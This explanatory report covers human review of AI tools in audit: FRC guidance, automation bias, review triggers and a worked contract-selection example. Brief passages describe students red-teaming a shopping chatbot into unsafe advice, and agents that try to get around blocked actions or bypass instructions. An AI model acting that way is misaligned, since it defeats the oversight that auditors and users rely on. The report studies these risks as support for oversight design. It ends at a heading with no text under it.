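# Human oversight of AI-assisted audit work

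## Audit work, the AI tools used in it and the purpose of human review

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's accounts, controls or conduct for people who rely on them but cannot check them themselves. Auditors now use AI tools to summarise documents, select items to test, draft the write-up and recommend conclusions. A named person is still responsible for the result, and human oversight is what that person does to check whether the tools' output is right before relying on it in the audit.

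The most familiar kind of audit is the financial audit. A company's managers prepare its yearly financial statements, and an outside firm gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change a decision that investors or lenders base on the accounts, so the same error can be material for a corner shop but not for a supermarket chain. The auditor does not check every transaction and offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.

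The confidence has to come from evidence such as invoices, contracts, stock counts and bank letters. A letter that the bank sends straight to the auditor is better evidence than a photocopy from the client's finance director. Auditing standards also require professional scepticism, which means staying alert to signs of error or fraud and testing a plausible explanation before accepting it.

Auditors record all of this in workpapers, the documents in the audit file that show what they did, what evidence they used and what they concluded. A junior team member typically prepares a workpaper. A more senior colleague reviews it and writes queries, which the junior answers. The engagement partner heads the team, takes responsibility for the whole audit and signs the opinion. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates this work and inspects audits of listed companies, banks and insurers.

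AI changes the bottom of the review chain. If a tool drafts the workpaper, the junior who would once have prepared it becomes its first reviewer and checks the AI output before the audit relies on it. This differs from a manager's review of a junior's workpaper. A manager with doubts can ask what the junior looked at, and has probably formed a view over the years of how careful that junior is. The reviewer of AI output has little beyond a fluent draft, unless somebody has designed the tool and the review to supply more.

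The same problem arises outside financial audit. Internal auditors examine their own organisation's controls and report to its board. Public-sector auditors check whether governments spend money lawfully and effectively. Other audits examine AI itself. Ontario's auditor general published one in May 2026 on the provincial government's use of AI, according to AMCTO's *AI in the Public Sector*. Twelve national audit offices, including those of Albania and Switzerland, examined how ready their governments are for AI. SAI Israel (2026), which coordinated the work, announced the joint report in March. More technical audits test AI models directly for hidden or dangerous behaviour, and other AI systems sometimes do much of the testing.

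### Generative and agentic tools

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces content in response to a prompt. In practice this means large language models (LLMs), which take in and write text. One example of its use in an audit, from the FRC's summary of the guidance, is translating a document for the auditor to review.

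An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose them. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte, two of the largest accounting firms, are adopting these systems for tasks such as analysing financial statements. Usually one LLM acts as the "orchestrator". It interprets the goal, draws up a programme of work, combines the results from other components and decides what to redo.

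The orchestrator can fail at each of those jobs. It may leave out part of the goal, or plan work that could never meet it. It may attribute a conclusion to another component that never produced it. The goal can also drift over a long run, because the system keeps compressing the original instruction to save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

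A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use. An auditor using a plain generative tool prompts each action and can look at each result, whereas one using an agentic tool may set the goal and return only at control points, where the tool stops for a human decision. The FRC reserves "review" for checking final outputs and uses "oversight" for what people do at control points. It also warns of amplification, where later steps magnify an error that was trivial at first. A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis may find it hard to trace the error to the step that caused it.

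### How widely auditors use them

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (July 2026) is the best single source on UK financial audit, because the FRC inspects actual audit files. The FRC describes the use of generative AI as accelerating and says some firms now use it to perform audit procedures and write audit documentation. It expects agentic AI "in the near future". Yet its inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI on audits in the past year. They increasingly saw older technology, such as software that scores transactions for risk or matches invoices to ledger entries.

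That seems at odds with the firms' own announcements. In April 2026 EY said it had rolled out agentic AI across its assurance business, covering 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 markets, as IT Brief New Zealand reported in *EY rolls out AI audit tools across global assurance* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because the FRC's findings come from its 2025–26 inspection cycle and probably miss most of what changed in the spring, and because a platform can "cover" an engagement even if the team barely uses its AI. The inspection findings deserve more weight as evidence of how auditors work day to day, though the announcements are probably the better guide to where the work is heading.

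Internal auditors report heavier use of AI. The IIA (2026), their professional body, surveyed 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America in late 2025 with AuditBoard, a company that sells audit software. Of these, 35% said their function used AI extensively in planning, and 35% said the same of reporting. In fieldwork, when auditors collect and test evidence, 19% reported extensive use and another 39% occasional use. In a September survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 15% of audit functions had defined, organised use cases, and about half of respondents described individual, ad hoc use. Ad hoc use makes review hard to design because each auditor uses the tool differently.

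Public-sector auditors are further behind. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026), in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, drew on consultations with 15 institutions for the OECD and found that adoption was at an early stage, with a gap between pilot projects and everyday use. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* lists drafting, summarising and translating documents among the uses.

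### Three risks and four mitigations

The FRC announced its March guidance in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), noting that it was the first on these tools from any audit regulator and repeating that the human auditor is always accountable. Eight audit firms had representatives in the working group behind the guidance. The FRC presents it as a record of good practice and says it is not a response to failures found in audits. So the guidance is a careful statement of what a regulator and large firms think sensible, but it contains no measurements of whether the practices work.

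The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three: deficient output, misuse of output, and non-compliant methodology.

Output is deficient when the tool gets something wrong, and the FRC names five ways an LLM can do this. Suppose an auditor asks a tool to summarise a long loan agreement and judge whether the client has kept its covenants (its promises to the bank), one of which is to keep debt below three times yearly earnings.

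| Deficiency | Meaning | In the loan summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | The summary cites a waiver from the bank that does not exist |
| Omission | Something that belongs in the output is missing | The summary leaves out the clause that makes the whole loan repayable after a breach |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning or emphasis | A binding limit on debt appears as a target |
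| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion does not follow | The client kept its covenants last year, so it has kept them this year |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or earlier output without good reason | The limit is 3.0 times earnings on one page and 3.5 on the next |

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reviewer can spot the inconsistency, and perhaps the bad reasoning, from the summary alone. To catch the invented waiver and the softened limit, the reviewer has to compare the summary with the agreement. To find the missing clause, they have to read the parts of the agreement that the summary leaves out, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

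Errors in an AI tool's output can come from what the auditor gives it. An auditor may upload last year's memo as background, and the tool may then base its output partly on facts that are no longer true. A reviewer who wrote the prompt is therefore partly checking their own work.

Misuse happens when the output is fine but the person misinterprets it. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the lease sections it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts, so never looks for other obligations that the client should have set money aside to cover.

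A firm's methodology is non-compliant when it lets teams rely on AI in ways that fail to meet auditing standards. The FRC's main concern here is that there may be no way to compare the evidence from an AI tool with the evidence from an auditor's sample. The tool may examine every item in a population, but its evidence about each item may be less conclusive. Reviewing a single workpaper more carefully will not fix this, because the reviewer is following rules that require too little.

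The FRC sets out four kinds of mitigation for deficient output. A firm can design the system well, for example by splitting a hard task into steps or making the tool cite its sources. It can certify the tool, which means testing it for a particular use before release. It can train staff and restrict how they use the tool. It can also have people review the output and oversee the tool as it runs. The FRC lets firms trade these mitigations off against each other. If a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing reveals less about how the tool will behave when they use it, and review may need to be heavier. The amount of review differs widely between the FRC's two worked examples. In one, the auditor reads the original board minutes as well as the summary, while the other has no contract-by-contract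 check.

The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the procedure as a whole lowers audit risk by more than the alternatives would. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 invoices, ten are misstated. An auditor who tests 25 at random has about a 22% chance of picking at least one of them. A tool that checks all 1,000 and detects 60% of the misstatements will flag six. The tool misses four but is still the better choice, provided that someone follows up the flags and there are not hundreds of false ones.

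To make this trade-off, a firm has to know how many of the tool's errors its reviewers catch. Suppose a tool gets one summary in twenty wrong. If reviewers catch four in five of those errors, one summary in a hundred is still wrong after review, but if they catch only one in five, four in a hundred are. A firm that assumed the higher catch rate when it decided how accurate the tool had to be, but whose reviewers achieve the lower one, will have four times as many wrong summaries as it planned for.

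### How a review can fail

A reviewer who finds something wrong can override the tool by rejecting or materially changing its output or recommendation. An override is needless if the output was right. Two opposite tendencies push reviewers towards the wrong choice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output even when other information gives reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, when one would have used the same advice from a person. In both cases the reviewer lets the source of the advice outweigh the evidence about it, so neither term covers trusting a tool that is usually right or distrusting a bad one.

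Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, the tool reports that the client kept its covenants, and the auditor agrees even though the accounts in front of them show debt well over the limit. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the tool did not flag it. For example, the tool's summary leaves out the repayment clause and the auditor doesn't look for it. (The FRC uses "omission" to mean a gap in the tool's output, whereas an error of omission is the person's failure to notice what is missing.) A missing clause, unlike wrong advice, gives the reviewer no statement to disagree with. Tools that select items for testing are especially likely to lead to errors of omission, since the items they don't select may get no further attention.

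Regulators know about the danger. IFIAR's *監査におけるテクノロジーの活用* (2026), a Japanese summary of a report by the international forum of audit regulators, lists over-reliance on outputs without enough scrutiny of the work behind them among the new risks. There is less advice on what to do about it. The FRC's guidance mentions automation bias in several places, so Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board at the accountancy body ICAEW, was slightly unfair to complain in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the FRC had left it "buried in just a single paragraph". But in nearly all of those places the FRC asks auditors to be aware of the bias, and where it mentions strategies for avoiding it, it does not say what they are.

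Auditors and accountants seem aware that AI can make mistakes. In a study for the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, reported by The Accountant, 72% of survey participants at Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier UK practice, feared that generative AI might produce incorrect output or support flawed decisions. This figure comes from only one firm, and concern about errors does not mean that staff regularly find them.

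A review can also fail without any bias. Rubber-stamping is approving output without the checking that the approval is supposed to certify, and a reviewer with forty workpapers to clear by Friday may do it even if they distrust the tool. Participants in roundtables held by the IAASB (2026), the international auditing standard-setter, called human-in-the-loop oversight "non-negotiable", but rubber-stamping satisfies that demand on paper. A careful reviewer, a biased one and one who never opened the document can all leave the same initials and date in the audit file, so other evidence is needed to show that whoever approved the work also checked it.

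## How reviewers come to accept wrong output and reject right output

Some auditors who approve a wrong draft never looked at the evidence, which is a failure of attention. Others saw something that didn't fit and went with the AI anyway, which is a failure of judgement. Both count as automation bias, but extra time might help only with the failure of attention.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants and traces automation bias to both sources. The review covers professional work in general rather than audit, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong in an audit than for estimating how often it does.

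### Why wrong output gets through

Checking takes attention, and reviewers are usually short of it. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that mental overload is the main obstacle to verifying automated output. The harder the output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. Summaries of long loan agreements are therefore a particular risk, because they are slow to check in full.

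Rare errors make this problem worse. Suppose a tool gets one summary in fifty wrong and a proper check takes fifteen minutes. The reviewer then does an average of twelve and a half hours of checking for every error. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time and might never hear about the other 2%, because few people reopen a finished workpaper, so reviewers learn to stop checking. Romeo and Conti describe this as a paradox in which people trust accurate automation more and are therefore less likely to notice when it fails.

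A better tool may therefore improve the audit by less than its gain in accuracy suggests. In a hypothetical case, a tool improves from 10% wrong summaries to 2%, and its reviewers relax from catching 70% of the errors to catching 20%. The share of summaries still wrong after review falls from 3% to 1.6%, a reduction of about 47%, even though the tool makes 80% fewer errors.

Fluent drafts also remove a warning sign. A junior's bad workpaper often has visible flaws, such as totals that don't add up or a sentence that trails off where the junior got confused. An LLM's prose is about equally smooth whether or not the facts are right. A finished draft also changes the reviewer's question from "what does this contract oblige the client to do?" to "is anything wrong with this paragraph?", which the reviewer can answer without opening the contract.

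People who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, even if they mean to think for themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring. For example, if a tool estimates that 4% of a client's customers will not pay their bills, an auditor who would otherwise have said 7% might settle on 5% and believe that changing the number made the judgement independent. Edits to a draft therefore don't prove that the reviewer judged it independently. Anchoring is why some designs have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

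According to a study that Romeo and Conti cite, people who are confident in their own view but know little about how AI works may rely too much on a model whose output matches that view, and too little on one whose output would correct it.

Finally, people try less hard when they think somebody else has checked, which is a particular danger in audit because several people review the same work. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors, independently of each other, catch 84% between them. If each eases off because the other is there, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone. A message saying that a second AI tool has already checked the draft could also make reviewers ease off.

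Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that auditors who hand work to generative AI will gradually come to feel that their own effort makes little difference, and that this will harm their judgement on later tasks that aren't automated. In their first planned experiment, junior auditors will either do a task on a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt an AI tool to do it, then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors will do the same, then complete another audit task used to measure their judgement.

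Holmstrom and Peters propose a study but report no results. They chose a task that the AI can complete without human help, so the auditors should have few errors to catch. The study is therefore not quite a test of how auditors review AI-written workpapers.

Reviewers' skills may fade along with their motivation. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied deskilling, complacency and the "illusion of competence" in audit firms, and found the firms prepared to address these risks by controlling how AI tools are deployed and training early-career auditors. The study is qualitative, so it shows that firms have thought about these risks but not whether they have solved them.

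### Students auditing a shopping chatbot

Some of the most direct evidence on over-acceptance comes from an audit of an AI system, reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, 71 students at a US university tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by recommending something dangerous, inventing a product's specifications or ignoring the customer's budget. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing.

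Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. Thirty-five started without it and 36 with it, so that practice would not favour either condition. In both rounds the student chose a product and a type of failure, sent the chatbot a message designed to provoke that failure, read the reply and filed a report.

In the assisted round, the students had three AI agents. A Scenario Generator suggested messages to send. After the conversation, a Detector read it and flagged any failure, with a category and a risk level. A Report Generator then drafted the report. The student could reject or change anything the agents produced.

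The help raised the students' average attack success rate, the share of messages that made the chatbot fail, from 4.0% to 14.2%. Across all the students, 51 of 310 messages succeeded with help and 11 of 248 without it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse and 35 had no success in either round. Students also tried more attack strategies with help, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5.

Some students showed signs of anchoring. Of the 71 students, 33 sent only messages that the Scenario Generator had written. Six described being anchored by its suggestions, including one who "started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style". This was not necessarily bad, because some students may have picked up better techniques. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted round and 4.4% in the unassisted one.

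The students made fewer changes to the output of the other two agents. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges. The student's category matched the Detector's in 264 of those 275, or 96%, and the student's severity rating matched its risk level in 222. Of the 160 reports filed with the Report Generator available, students submitted 150 unedited. The typical assisted report was 52 words, compared with 16 for an unassisted one. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

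Park and colleagues conclude that it matters which part of the reasoning the AI takes over. When the AI suggests a message, the student still decides what to try and how to interpret the reply, but a flag or a drafted report already contains the AI's judgement.

### What the agreement can prove

If the Detector chose the right category 96% of the time, a perfectly careful student would have matched it about that often, so 264 matches out of 275 do not by themselves show rubber-stamping.

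The study can't show how often students caught the Detector's errors, because it had no independent judgement of the conversations. Students departed from the Detector's category 11 times. If the Detector was wrong in exactly 11 cases, they may have caught every error, but if it was wrong in 55, they caught at most one in five.

The student's and the Detector's labels could also have matched even if neither influenced the other. A student who wanted to test safety would pick "safety" at the start, and the Scenario Generator would then suggest messages designed to draw out unsafe advice. If the chatbot gave such advice, "safety" would be the obvious label for both the student and the Detector.

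The Detector flagged 275 exchanges, but only 51 counted as successful attacks. So in at least 224 flagged exchanges, the final verdict was that the attack had failed. Either the students overruled the Detector on whether the attack had succeeded but left its label in place, or the labels did not mean that the chatbot had failed.

The severity ratings suggest that the labels were at least partly to blame. With AI help, students rated 133 exchanges High or Critical, and at least 82 of those were failed attacks. Working alone, they rated 35 exchanges High or Critical, and at least 24 of those were failed attacks. Careless acceptance of the Detector's ratings could explain the first result but not the second. One plausible reading is that students were rating how dangerous the request was, not how badly the chatbot had answered it.

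If so, a student who kept the Detector's label was not necessarily endorsing a false finding.

AI also partly shaped the students' verdicts. Park and colleagues used an LLM to extract each verdict from the student's reflections and report, and AI had drafted many of those reports. Some of the rise in attack success may therefore come from agents persuading students to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations again without knowing which condition each came from.

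The unedited reports are better evidence of disengagement, though still not of error. The drafts were only three or four sentences long, and students with 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible had little reason to polish them. But some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless replies, and one said the Detector "wanted to over report". Only one report in sixteen was edited, so few students can have acted on such doubts by rewriting the draft. The study shows that an AI draft largely determines what goes on file. Researchers would need to know which drafts were wrong, for instance by planting some mistakes, to measure how many errors go on file as a result.

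### When auditors discount good evidence

Experienced auditors can also reject correct output. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors give evidence less weight when it comes from an AI system. The working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of about four years' experience.

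The seniors played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. A bank has to set money aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover, and the amount depends partly on the value of the property that secures them. The audit firm's evidence suggested the bank had valued the property too generously, set aside too little and potentially overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to make an adjustment. Each senior then recommended an adjustment.

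The experiment varied the source of the contrary evidence and the bank's method for updating property values. Some seniors read that the firm's in-house valuation specialists had produced the evidence, and others read that an AI system called Amadeus had. The evidence was identical, and the case materials described both sources as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm. In the structured version of the bank's method, managers applied detailed market price indices. In the less structured version, they relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts.

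| Bank's method | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI system |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | $19.8m | $11.2m |
| Less structured | $22.1m | $19.9m |

When the bank's method looked structured, seniors who received evidence from AI proposed adjustments about 43% smaller than those who received the same evidence from people. When the method looked less structured, the source of the evidence made no statistically significant difference.

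The case had no provably right answer, so $11.2 million was not necessarily too low. But the same evidence can't justify nearly $20 million when it comes from a person and $11 million when it comes from a machine, unless there is good reason to trust the machine less. There may have been, since only 4% of the seniors had worked with AI on an audit, and some wariness of an unfamiliar system is reasonable even if the firm has approved it. The seniors worried more about the AI system's expertise and thought its evidence less likely to convince the bank's managers, but the result held after statistical controls for both concerns.

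The seniors thought better of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, whichever source had contradicted it. But this better opinion reduced their adjustments more when the contradicting evidence came from the AI. This is worrying because a structured method can still be biased. In the structured version, the bank had used only the two most aggressive of the three indices that the audit firm examined.

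The finding that client structure changes the effect of the evidence's source is less certain than the general effect. The working paper excludes 29 of 199 seniors who answered questions about the case incorrectly. Twelve of them came from the group that matters most for this finding, those with AI evidence and a structured client, which left 35 in that group. The one-tailed p-value for the finding is 0.02 with those exclusions and 0.16, which is weak evidence, with all 199 seniors. The general effect doesn't depend on this result. Averaged over both kinds of client, seniors proposed $16.1 million with AI evidence and $21.0 million with human evidence.

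### Judging advice by its source

Auditors also judge human advice by who gives it. *Does Status Equal Substance?* (2024) found that high-status specialists can make auditors more willing to challenge a client, because the auditor has a strong ally. The auditors seemed aware that they were relying on the specialist's influence rather than the specialist's competence. So a firm would not eliminate the problem by replacing its AI tools with people.

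Thin explanations seem to encourage reviewers to judge output by its source. In *Tell Me More?*, auditors who received a less detailed explanation of a specialist's methods thought less about the evidence, and their judgements then showed signs of algorithm aversion. An earlier version of that work, *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022), treats the human or non-human source as a mental shortcut that people use when they aren't thinking hard. This suggests that automation bias and algorithm aversion can have the same cause. Hurried reviewers approve the output if they like the tool and reject it if they don't, in both cases without checking the underlying evidence.

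Experience with a tool can raise or lower trust in it. Romeo and Conti note that reliable systems build trust but that a failure, particularly the first, can destroy much of it. Some researchers think this is because people expect computers to be perfect and so judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In a 2015 study cited in the Commerford working paper, people continued to avoid an algorithm even after learning that its predictions were better than their own. The same auditor might approve a tool's first two hundred summaries with little checking, then find an embarrassing mistake in the next one and ignore the tool's good advice for months.

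Familiarity with AI may reverse the aversion. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives assessed an auditor's valuation of a patent. Executives whose companies already used AI accepted more from an AI source than from a human one. These executives were the auditor's clients rather than auditors, but the result suggests that the wariness in the Commerford experiment may no longer hold now that AI tools are common.

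How much reviewers rely on an AI also depends on what kind it is. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* reports two experiments on how people respond to learning and fixed algorithms when estimates are more or less uncertain. In the first, auditors were more willing to rely on advice from a learning algorithm. The second recruited people online who had business degrees (Gies Business, 2025). A firm that describes its tool as "adaptive" may therefore change how much its staff rely on it without changing its accuracy.

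### Threatened expertise

Algorithm aversion may also depend more on the auditor than on the algorithm. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) argue that some auditors discount AI-based advice because it makes them feel that their expertise is going out of date. Their two experiments have since appeared in *Contemporary Accounting Research*.

The participants were highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. When asked to rank their professional skills, they largely put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Audit firms are now heavily promoting these lower-ranked skills.

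In the first experiment, some auditors wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Then, in what looked like an unrelated task, they assessed the discount rate that a client had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future money into today's money, and a small change in the rate can change the value a lot. For example, £10 million due in ten years is worth about £6.1 million today at 5% but only about £4.6 million at 8%. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive. The versions differed only in the specialist's reliance on AI.

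Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when the advice relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as worse, though the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same either way. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the AI-based advice.

The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute to work. Without such a group, the first experiment can't show whether writing about strengths helps or writing about weaknesses harms. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did, so writing about strengths seems to have had an effect of its own. Moone (2026), in *Study*, quotes one of the researchers calling the effects "really strong", but gives no sample or effect sizes, so it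 is hard to say how much difference a firm should expect.

Moone also reports a suggestion that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", because "upskilling" can imply that staff lack expertise. Trying this would take almost no effort, but the experiments tested a writing exercise, not this change in wording.

A bigger reservation is that the specialist's advice was good in every version of the case. The experiments show that auditors who feel secure in their skills accept more good advice from an AI-reliant specialist, but not whether they would also accept more bad advice. An exercise that simply made people more agreeable would have produced the same results.

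### Why general distrust is not enough

In both the Commerford and the Peecher experiments, auditors who discounted the AI-based evidence were being less cautious, because they sided with the client's managers instead. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defensive auditors were less sceptical and more accepting of aggressive estimates. Whether the dangerous mistake is wrongly accepting AI output or wrongly rejecting it depends on the content of the output.

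| Reviewer's mistake | The output says the accounts are fine | The output says there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong output | A misstatement may get through | The team chases a problem that isn't there |
| Rejects right output | The team does unnecessary work | A misstatement may get through |

A general warning about automation bias leads reviewers to accept less wrong output but reject more right output. For example, a trusting reviewer might check 200 AI-drafted conclusions, 20 of which are wrong, and override 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 180 right ones. After a stern memo from the firm, the same reviewer might override 14 of the wrong ones and 35 of the right ones, catching six more errors but making 26 more needless overrides.

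Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, this reviewer is no better than before at telling right output from wrong and only objects on weaker evidence. That can still be worthwhile if missing an error would do serious harm and an override means only an hour of extra work. It is not worthwhile if many of the needless overrides dismiss real problems in the client's accounts. A firm that counted only the errors caught could not tell these two cases apart.

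The better aim is discrimination, meaning that reviewers override wrong output and leave right output alone. To override 14 of the wrong conclusions and still only 9 of the right ones, a reviewer needs information that differs between the two groups. It might be the contract that the AI summarized, or a confidence score in the accounting software that actually falls when the software is likely to be wrong.

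## When a human must look: triggers for review

Reviewers can correct only the output they look at, but looking at everything takes a lot of time. Firms therefore set triggers, which are stated conditions that make human review of an output or action compulsory. An example is "Review every summary of a lease worth more than £1 million." An instruction to "review where appropriate" is too vague to be a trigger, because two auditors could apply it differently and both be within the rules.

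| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the tool produces | In principle, any error | Errors that a tired or trusting reviewer passes over |
| Fixed control point, such as the end of planning | Mistakes made before that point, while they are cheap to fix | Mistakes made afterwards |
| Amount, materiality or type of judgement | Errors in items known to be large or difficult | Small errors that add up |
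| Conflict with other evidence | Output that contradicts what the team knows | Errors that fit the team's expectations |
| The tool's own uncertainty | Ambiguous cases | Confident errors |
| Time or number of actions | Agents that get stuck or wander off | Mistakes made quickly |
| Random selection | Common errors of any kind, including kinds nobody predicted | Rare errors |

### Setting triggers in advance

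Auditors can review everything when the volume is small. A board might meet ten times a year, so the hypothetical firm in the FRC's board-minutes example can have an auditor read all the minutes as well as the AI summary. The firm considers whether a more elaborate tool could make that reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be consistently good enough. It also sets a conflict trigger, which requires the auditor to study the cited passages more closely if part of the summary doesn't fit what they already knew about the client.

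Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, and letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. In an audit, emailing a client's bank is irreversible, and an agent that opens the payroll files when it is supposed to be testing stock counts is behaving atypically.

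One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such a list into rules. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT support request on how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a cross-section of them. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos can automate this much because every action in the largest group is reversible. Fewer audit tasks would qualify, since a wrong conclusion is hard to reverse once the partner has signed the opinion.

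A trigger based on amount is an obvious choice because auditors already think in terms of materiality, but it has two weaknesses. First, a £50,000 limit lets through forty errors of £10,000 each, which total £400,000. Second, if the amount comes from the tool's own output, the tool's mistakes can keep items from being reviewed. For example, a £5 million contract misread as £500,000 would fall below a £1 million trigger. Taking the amount from the client's ledger avoids this second problem if the ledger is right.

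Conflict triggers, by contrast, need no estimate of size, but they work badly when the tool's wrong answer is the one everyone expects. If a client has kept its loan covenants for six years, a summary that wrongly says it kept them in the seventh will surprise nobody. Software can apply some of these checks more reliably than people. The FRC suggests rules that test whether figures fall within plausible ranges and agree with one another.

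Agentic tools need review triggers while they are still working. The FRC says that control points may occur when an intermediate output is ready, before the tool takes a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. Early checks are particularly valuable because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent plans to test sales from the wrong year, a reviewer who checks the plan can fix it in a minute rather than rerun the whole test later.

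Limits on activity are a cruder trigger for review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a limit in the company's coding agent. In auto mode, an automated check replaces most requests for human approval and blocks actions that look dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user about each action. Such a limit can stop an agent that repeatedly tries to get around an obstacle, but not one that makes a single bad assumption and finishes quickly.

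A firm also has to decide whether to write a trigger into the agent's instructions, such as "ask before contacting the client", or build it into the email software so that nothing is sent without an auditor's approval. IMDA prefers the second approach where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. It also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable, so an audit agent that needs approval at 2 a.m. on deadline day should wait for it.

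### The FRC's contract-review example

The FRC's second worked example combines a rule-based trigger with escalation by the tool. Auditors checking a company's revenue often test a sample of its customer contracts, and this tool picks the contracts where the company is more likely to have recorded revenue wrongly. It works in five steps:

1. **Indexing.** The tool splits the contracts into segments and gives each a fixed identifier, so that later steps can cite it.
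2. **Extraction.** An LLM looks for specified warning signs. Some are unambiguous, such as a refund clause, a bonus or a contract length over a set limit. Others need judgement, such as whether control of what the customer is buying passes gradually, which affects when the company may count the revenue.
3. **Evaluation.** The LLM assesses the signs that need judgement, with a separate prompt for each.
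4. **Scoring.** An ordinary calculation combines the signs into a risk score, giving some more weight than others.
5. **Selection.** Every contract that scores above a threshold goes into the sample, and the auditor tests it.

The FRC gives no weights, so suppose a refund clause is worth two points, gradual transfer of control is worth three, and the tool selects contracts scoring more than four. A contract with both features scores five and goes into the sample. If the LLM wrongly classifies control as passing all at once, the same contract scores two and the auditor may never open it.

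The auditor considers whether the classification as a whole fits their understanding of the client, but the firm's methodology doesn't require anyone to check it contract by contract. While testing the selected contracts, the auditor also watches for signs that the tool is ranking contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected. The tool can trigger review too, because the LLM is prompted to ask for human judgement if it isn't confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. The firm gives auditors criteria for answering these requests.

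Under this arrangement, an auditor loses some time if the tool selects a harmless contract, but a dangerous contract that the tool leaves out may never come to anyone's attention. Lowering the threshold reduces that risk by putting more contracts in the sample, but auditors then have to test each extra one.

Escalation closes only part of this gap, because it doesn't catch errors the LLM makes with confidence. Suppose a contract calls its refunds "service credits" and the LLM doesn't recognise them as refunds. It reports that there is no refund clause, without flagging any uncertainty, so nobody is alerted to the error.

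Certification therefore has to cover confident errors. The FRC's example includes contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, along with some intentionally ambiguous cases to see whether the LLM would escalate them. The ambiguous cases are useful, but they test only situations where doubt is the right response. The firm also needs cases that look clear but aren't, and it should count the errors that the tool doesn't escalate. If a tool misclassifies 40 of 1,000 test contracts and escalates 25 of those, the firm should plan its other checks around the remaining 15.

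The FRC says that because no human reviews each contract by default, performance in testing is a good proxy for performance in use. This is partly right, since there is no reviewer to change the result. But if a client's contracts differ from the test set, the tool's error rate on them could differ from the rate in testing, and without that review nobody would correct the errors.

### How well AI tools know when to ask

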